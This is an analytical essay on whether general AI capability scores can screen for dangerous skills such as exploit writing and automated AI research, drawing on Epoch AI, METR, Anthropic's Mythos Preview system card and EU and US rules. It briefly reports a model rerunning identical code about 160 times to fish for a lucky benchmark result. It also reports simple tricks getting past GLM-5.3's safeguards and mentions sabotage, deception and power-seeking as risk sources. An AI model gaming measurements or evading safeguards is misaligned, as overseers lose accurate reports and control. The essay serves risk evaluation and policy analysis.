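Principal component analysis needs a complete table, but developers rarely run new models on old tests or old models on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way round this that puts models and tests on the same scale. Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability, *C*, and each test gets a difficulty, *D*. The expected score is

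score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a curve shaped like a stretched S that rises from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, it scores 50%. The number α describes how sharply scores rise around that point, and it is different for each test.

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting. Here is how the two would do on two invented tests, both with an α of 3:

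| Test | Difficulty | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 2.0 | 33% | 88% |
| Harder | 3.5 | 0.6% | 7% |

The easier test separates the models clearly. On the harder one, both are near the bottom of the curve, so a small sample of questions might not show a difference between them.

In practice, Ho and colleagues worked backward from the scores to estimate capabilities and difficulties. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. That was enough because the tests had models in common. If one model took both an old test and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is. The researchers can then compare a model that took only the old test with a model that took only the new one.

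Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully describes what a model can do, but theirs explained an average of 81% of the variation in results on tests with more than 40 scores. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of repairing software and worse on one that involved images, and Google's models tended to do the reverse.

The index also predicts METR's time horizon, a measure closer to the skills a catastrophe would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it can complete about half the time. The index explained 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale. For individual tests with enough data, the median was 62%. Long tasks require a model to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes, so this is some of the best evidence that broad test scores track the practical competence on which the third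 step depends. However, the tasks were mostly ordinary software work, and nobody was trying to stop the model.

The public version of the index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking two models than for measuring the gap between them. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its own field, so an evaluator who skips specialised tests on low scorers could miss what such a model can do.

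Epoch AI also publishes indexes for particular fields, including a Cyber ECI for hacking and related skills. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The field indexes are therefore useful for spotting a model that is unusually skilled in one field. They can't show whether hacking ability is rising faster than general ability across models, because the method stretches each field's scale to match the general one.

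### Why a high correlation can mislead

Even a correlation of 0.90 can be of little help in comparing the models that evaluators worry about most. Suppose that a dangerous skill depends mainly on general ability:

skill = 0.9 × general ability + 0.436 × everything else

"Everything else" might include a company's choice of training data. General ability and "everything else" are independent, and each has a variance of 1 across all models. The coefficient 0.436 gives the skill a variance of 1 too, since 0.9² + 0.436² = 0.81 + 0.19. The correlation between the skill and general ability is then 0.90.

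The leading models are much more alike. If the variance in general ability is only a tenth as large among them, general ability contributes 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081 to the variance of the skill, while everything else still contributes 0.19. The correlation among these models is then the square root of 0.081/0.271, or about 0.55.

| | All models | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the skill from general ability | 0.81 | 0.081 |
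| Variance in the skill from everything else | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Correlation | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Chance that the generally abler of two models also has more of the skill | 86% | 68% |

The last row assumes that both quantities follow a bell curve. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so among the leading models the general score is only a modest improvement on guessing. This is because those models differ less in general ability, not because the skill works differently in them.

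Ren and colleagues' models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than 70 billion. If their biology figure of 0.875 is an ordinary correlation, the same calculation would lower it to about 0.50 among similar models. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations are pushed up in the same way, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

So the evidence that dangerous skills rise with general capability is strongest in comparisons between small, old models and large, new ones. A regulator who wants to know which of three new models from rival companies is best at hacking would do much better to test their hacking than to compare their general capability.

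### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly because the model was so good at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured this ability on new and harder tests.

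One of these, ExploitGym, consists of 898 real flaws that developers have since fixed. For each one, the model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn that into an attack that runs forbidden code on the target machine. With some common defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times using the intended flaw, while Claude Opus 4.6, from a few months earlier, succeeded 15 times. Including attacks through other flaws, the totals were 226 and 36.

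Another test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs a website's code, with the standard defences on. Mythos Preview got full control of that part of the browser in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same setup, and only one other model on the leaderboard did so at all, twice, using special software of its own.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about writing exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, but the gap between the two models was large on several harder tests. Some people had thought the models were equally good, partly because they were looking at results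 from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

The seven months are measured against earlier cyber results, so they don't show that hacking skill rose faster than general capability. If Mythos Preview was just as far ahead of the trend in general ability, its hacking skill rose in step with that ability. Better programming, reasoning and persistence could all have made it a better hacker without any special training in hacking.

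A tenfold increase in successes could look like a sudden leap in one skill but come from a moderate, general improvement. If writing an exploit takes ten steps and one failure ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right 66% of the time will complete about 1.6% of its exploits. At 84% per step, it will complete 17.5%. These rates are close to those of Opus 4.6 (1.7%) and Mythos Preview (17.5%) on ExploitGym. Real exploits don't divide into ten equal steps, so the calculation only illustrates how this could happen.

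That would only partly support the use of general measures. Hacking ability would have risen because general ability did, as the argument predicts. But someone watching only the general score would have seen a moderate improvement and could not have known that it would increase successful attacks tenfold. Ernest Davis's remark about the long growth in brains before humans appeared raised the same possibility.

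### The sceptics' evidence

Critics of Anthropic's announcement focused on a different skill, finding flaws. An attacker needs both skills, first to find a flaw and then to develop an exploit for it. Epoch AI's review treats the two skills separately and reaches a different conclusion about each.

After Mythos Preview arrived, the number of serious flaws reported at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. With that much more searching, older models might have found many of the same flaws.

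The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a huge program, but anyone can run many copies of a cheap model in parallel on different parts of the code. If AISLE is right, models with unimpressive general scores already had a useful part of a dangerous skill, which is evidence that a low score doesn't rule out danger.

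Curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, had one of the most heavily checked codebases in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. However, curl is only one program, and there may not have been much left to find. Mozilla, by contrast, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers.

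Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Two skills that most people would call "hacking" therefore improved at different speeds, and even a score for cybersecurity alone would have hidden the difference. If AI models could already find plenty of flaws, attackers were held back by a shortage of exploits, and a model that could write them might increase the danger much more than an average of the two skills would suggest.

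### Do open models trail by the same amount?

Another way to check whether dangerous skills rise with general capability is to compare leading closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. If hacking ability simply follows general ability, open models should be about equally far behind in both.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones in general capability on 3 December 2026, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A publicly available closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. This method depends only on which model scored higher, so it avoids the problem of unequal steps on the scale. But the result depends on the date of measurement, since the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the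 weights in November and grew by a day every day after that.

Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of two slightly older open models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Lyptus Research compared models by the length of the hacking tasks they could complete and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

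Raschka's figure and Barry's come from different indexes, months and models. Epoch AI's own general index is a fairer comparison for Barry's figure. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open models had been an average of four months behind on that index since January.

| Source | Kind of ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | About 4 months |
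| AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber | About 5.7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

All three cyber lags are at least as long as both general lags, which suggests that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. But the difference is only a few months, and the choice of tests alone can produce a difference of that size. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to do well on well-known tests. If so, the general lag may be longer than it looks, and open models may be no further behind in hacking than in general ability.

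On either reading, open models have kept improving in both, so the two have risen together over a scale of months. This gives a rough forecast that when closed models gain a dangerous skill, a downloadable model will probably have it within a year. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. By September, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests at Anthropic, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

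GLM-5.3 also offers only weak evidence that one skill can run ahead of the others. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym test but did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests. Epoch AI suspects that flaws in CyberGym prevent the best models from scoring much higher, and differences near the top of such a test mean very little. The cyber index, which draws on many tests, still puts GLM-5.3 months behind the leaders.

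Kimi K3.1 Pro is a clearer case of a dangerous skill diverging from general capability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's account of how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The model had the highest general score of any open model in Raschka's comparison. An evaluator who used general scores to estimate hacking ability would probably guess too high for this model, and would guess too low for one whose developer had put extra effort into hacking.

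## General scores as a screen in company policy and law

Overestimating Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability would do little harm, because a hacking test would soon correct the guess. Skipping the hacking test because of an unimpressive general score would be a more serious mistake. One response is for evaluators to use general scores to decide when to investigate further, and specific tests to decide what to do. Similarly, doctors measure nearly every patient's blood pressure because it is cheap, but they don't decide to operate based on the reading.

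False alarms are acceptable in a screen because they only lead to more testing, but a low score must rule danger out, as it did in the invented world A.

### Anthropic's test for runaway progress

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview discusses one of the dangers in the company's policy, which is that AI will speed up AI research so much that each model helps build the next one faster. A model crosses the policy's threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

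Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need. Mythos Preview did too well on the tasks for Anthropic to rule it out this way. It sped up the training of a language model 52-fold, in a task where a fourfold gain counts as four to eight hours of skilled human work. Once every recent model passes a test, the company can't use a pass to judge how near the threshold is.

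So Anthropic looked at the general trend instead, using its own version of Epoch AI's index, built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. It reasoned that if AI were greatly speeding up AI research, the rise in general capability would speed up too. If capability isn't rising faster than before, Anthropic can be "reasonably sure" that AI isn't having that effect, but if it is rising faster, someone has to find out why.

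The inference also requires that nothing else slowed progress. Suppose a chip shortage had halved the pace of human-driven progress while AI doubled the pace of the remaining research. The index would keep rising at its old rate, and the screen would miss the AI-driven speedup it was meant to detect.

### Measuring the bend

To look for a change of pace, Anthropic took the index scores of its leading models over time, split the history at one of the earlier models, and fitted a straight line to each part. Then it calculated

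slope ratio = rate of improvement after the split ÷ rate of improvement before it

A ratio of 1 means no change. The ratio depends on where the split goes. As a simplified example, suppose a company releases a model every six months, and its five models so far score 100, 106, 112, 118 and 136. Only the last score departs from the earlier pace of one point a month.

| Split at | Points per month before | Points per month after | Slope ratio |
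|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Third model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fourth model | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

An early split dilutes the jump by mixing it with months of ordinary progress. Anthropic tried splitting the line at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Progress had sped up in every case, but the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so the estimated speedup depends heavily on where the line is split.

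Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain. Most of the tests were too easy for it, so few could help determine its score. Anthropic considers the choice of tests the greatest source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make the model's strengths look larger or smaller.

### Four reasons not to blame AI

The screen had raised an alarm, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI wasn't the cause.

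Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved said in interviews that they had made the advances without much help from the models available at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information.

The second reason is that the rise up to Mythos Preview could only reflect help from *earlier* models, so it couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. That is true, but it is also a serious weakness in the screen, because if Mythos Preview could greatly speed up research, the index would start to show it only when its successors arrived.

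Third, faster work by individuals doesn't speed up the whole field by the same factor, because research also needs computing power to try ideas at scale. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the pace of overall progress. It estimated that doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

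When Anthropic followed up on early reports that the model had made major discoveries, the model's contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. Sometimes it had reliably carried out a human's plan rather than coming up with the idea itself. Anthropic concedes some selection bias, because it checked the impressive claims and didn't look for contributions that everyone had overlooked.

Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold mainly from using it every day, rather than from any of these. In one case the model ran about 160 more experiments on a program it had finished optimising, most of them reruns of identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Only one of 18 staff surveyed thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, though four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic admits that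 its judgement is hard for others to check, and is less confident in it than it was for any earlier model.

Anthropic also admits that a model with extreme specialised skills in the right areas might speed up research dramatically without being able to do most researchers' jobs. The company thinks this unlikely and expects that its staff would notice. That expectation may be reasonable for a company whose researchers use the model all day, but an outside evaluator with only a general score would have no comparable way to notice.

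### What decided the release

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable overall, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It had never held such a review before. Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a discussion of risk whenever it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report.

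However, Anthropic restricted access largely because of the model's hacking skill, and it says its scaling policy didn't require the restriction. A jump in the general index would have been a good reason to test for hacking, but Anthropic couldn't have concluded from it that it should offer the model only to organisations that maintain important software.

The results of the biological tests were more mixed. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview couldn't give a team enough help to make a new kind of biological weapon, citing fairly general weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and difficulty telling good ideas from bad. A defender of general measures could fairly argue that a better all-round scientist would cross that threshold. But on a test of evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders, Mythos Preview did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are less capable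 overall.

### Google DeepMind's index and METR's time horizons

Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own research in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but finds no significant acceleration of the process as a whole. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

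Both companies had a model that beat the trend, and both attributed this to something other than AI. Their explanations may well be right, but an index can't confirm them. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, said AI's help in building successor models was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

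METR tracks the trend with time horizons, which are based on the length of the tasks a model can complete. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

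Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, while METR's current figure is 3.6 months. The 27-hour result comes from different tasks, which alone could explain the gap, so the shorter doubling time isn't clear evidence that progress is speeding up. Every measure of the general trend has this problem, because models outgrow old tests and evaluators have to link the results to those from new ones.

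### Thresholds for single skills

When the companies decide what safeguards a model needs, they mostly use separate thresholds for separate dangers.

| Company | Policy | Areas with their own thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 (April 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; opportunities for high-stakes sabotage; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
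| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research |

OpenAI's framework has two levels in each area. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's work on misalignment as an exploratory part of its framework. By Gemini 4 Argon, Google was also assessing loss of control against capability levels.

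These lists depend on judgement, and companies disagree. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes earlier versions of two of them, in which OpenAI included persuasion and Google DeepMind had no threshold for manipulation. During 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. These changes give some reason to doubt that a list of dangerous skills can ever be complete. A trigger for closer scrutiny based on general capability at least doesn't depend on which skills a company listed that year.

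McDermid and colleagues, who are safety engineers, raise a more basic objection: nobody can judge the risk of a capability apart from its use. The same humanoid robot needs a gentle grip in a care home and a reliable off switch in a factory. They also point out that skill at AI research could be a common cause of all the other dangers, since a model with that skill could help produce them. This may be why two companies track a general index for that danger in particular.

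Anthropic's threshold for sabotage partly addresses the objection about use. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and it requires only a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but also the one that probably poses the greatest risk from misbehaviour. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients up far more dangerous climbs. General ability therefore raises this risk partly because people are willing to let a more capable model do more.

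### Training compute as a legal screen

Lawmakers have a harder problem than companies because they must decide which developers a law covers before anyone has tested the models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in the United States and abroad that developers of the most advanced models should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Legislators have often identified those models by the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can estimate in advance.

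Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token of text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' small models used less than 1/400 of the threshold amount.

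A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that it is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data, types of input and output, and reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. They also include how many tasks the model can do without further training, how readily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. Compute is therefore a first filter, and the fuller test includes learning speed and access to tools, which a general exam score would leave out.

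The code of practice then sorts the sources of risk that developers should examine into capabilities, such as offensive hacking; propensities, such as power-seeking or resistance to having goals changed; and affordances, such as tools, the number of users and the way the developer releases the model. In effect, European law uses a rough measure of general capability to decide which developers must assess these risks, and the assessment itself covers these more specific factors.

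The main criticism of compute thresholds is that compute is a poor and worsening guide to danger. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and a model can become much more capable after training if it is given better tools or more computation per answer. A small biological model trained with a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations can also be hazardous.

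Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve only as an initial filter, after which regulators should use other evidence to choose safeguards. Compute suits this role because it is easy to measure, developers know it before they train a model, and a threshold spares small companies the cost of rules meant for the largest. This answers the complaint that compute measures danger badly, since a filter needn't measure it well. Small biological models still need separate rules, which no adjustment of the threshold could replace.

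### Limiting the rate of progress

A bill under discussion in the United States would give general capability a bigger role. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced its outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the resulting discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous.

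The draft would also let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent organisations for testing. MONITOR would require approval before release, and FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards.

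A regulator enforcing a limit on capability growth would need to measure that growth, and would meet the same difficulties as Anthropic. If a rule barred capability from rising at more than twice its earlier pace, Mythos Preview could comply or break the rule by a wide margin, because its slope ratio ranges from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where the regulator splits the trend. The company would have every reason to argue for the split and the set of tests that favoured it. A limit on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but it would be open to the same criticisms as compute thresholds.

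Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, though the power to order an emergency halt would apply almost immediately. At the pace METR currently reports, time horizons would double five times in that time, a 32-fold increase.

### When a screen fails

A screen based on general capability scores fails if a model's skill in a dangerous area can reach the danger threshold before its general score is high enough to trigger further tests.

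Suppose a score is the average of 100 tests, one of them on hacking, and the rule is to investigate any model that beats the last fully tested one by two points. A developer trains a new version heavily on exploits. Its hacking result rises from 10 to 90 and nothing else changes, so the average rises by 0.8 points, too little to trigger an investigation. The screen would miss this model even if hacking and general ability had a correlation of 0.9 across all earlier models.

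Several ordinary changes can have this effect.

| Change | General score | Training compute | Dangerous skill or reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a much larger model on everything | Rises | Rises | Usually rises |
| Retraining an existing model on one hazardous subject | Barely moves | Rises slightly | Rises |
| Adding better tools after release | Unchanged until someone retests | Unchanged | Rises |
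| Running thousands of copies together | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rises |

The leading companies have made most of their progress in the way the first row describes, which is why general screens have worked reasonably well for their models. The changes in the other rows take few resources, and people outside those companies can also make them if the model's weights are public.

Anthropic's screen for automated research is unusual because it measures the effect of the dangerous skill. Even a very narrow talent for AI research would eventually show up in the index if it made later models improve faster. Skill with weapons or cyberattacks would not show up this way, so a model could help someone build a pathogen while every general index stayed flat.

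One remedy is to give every new model a quick test for each known danger, whatever its general score, and to repeat the tests whenever the developer changes its training, tools or access. The European code has a similar rule, which lets a developer do less testing for a particular risk if the new model is similar to one already judged safe, scores no higher on quick tests relevant to that risk, and has no known difference in capabilities, propensities or affordances that is likely to make it more dangerous. Under such a rule, a hacking test would catch the retrained model in the example. But if the developer had trained it in a dangerous skill that nobody had thought to list, neither the general score nor the quick tests would reveal it.
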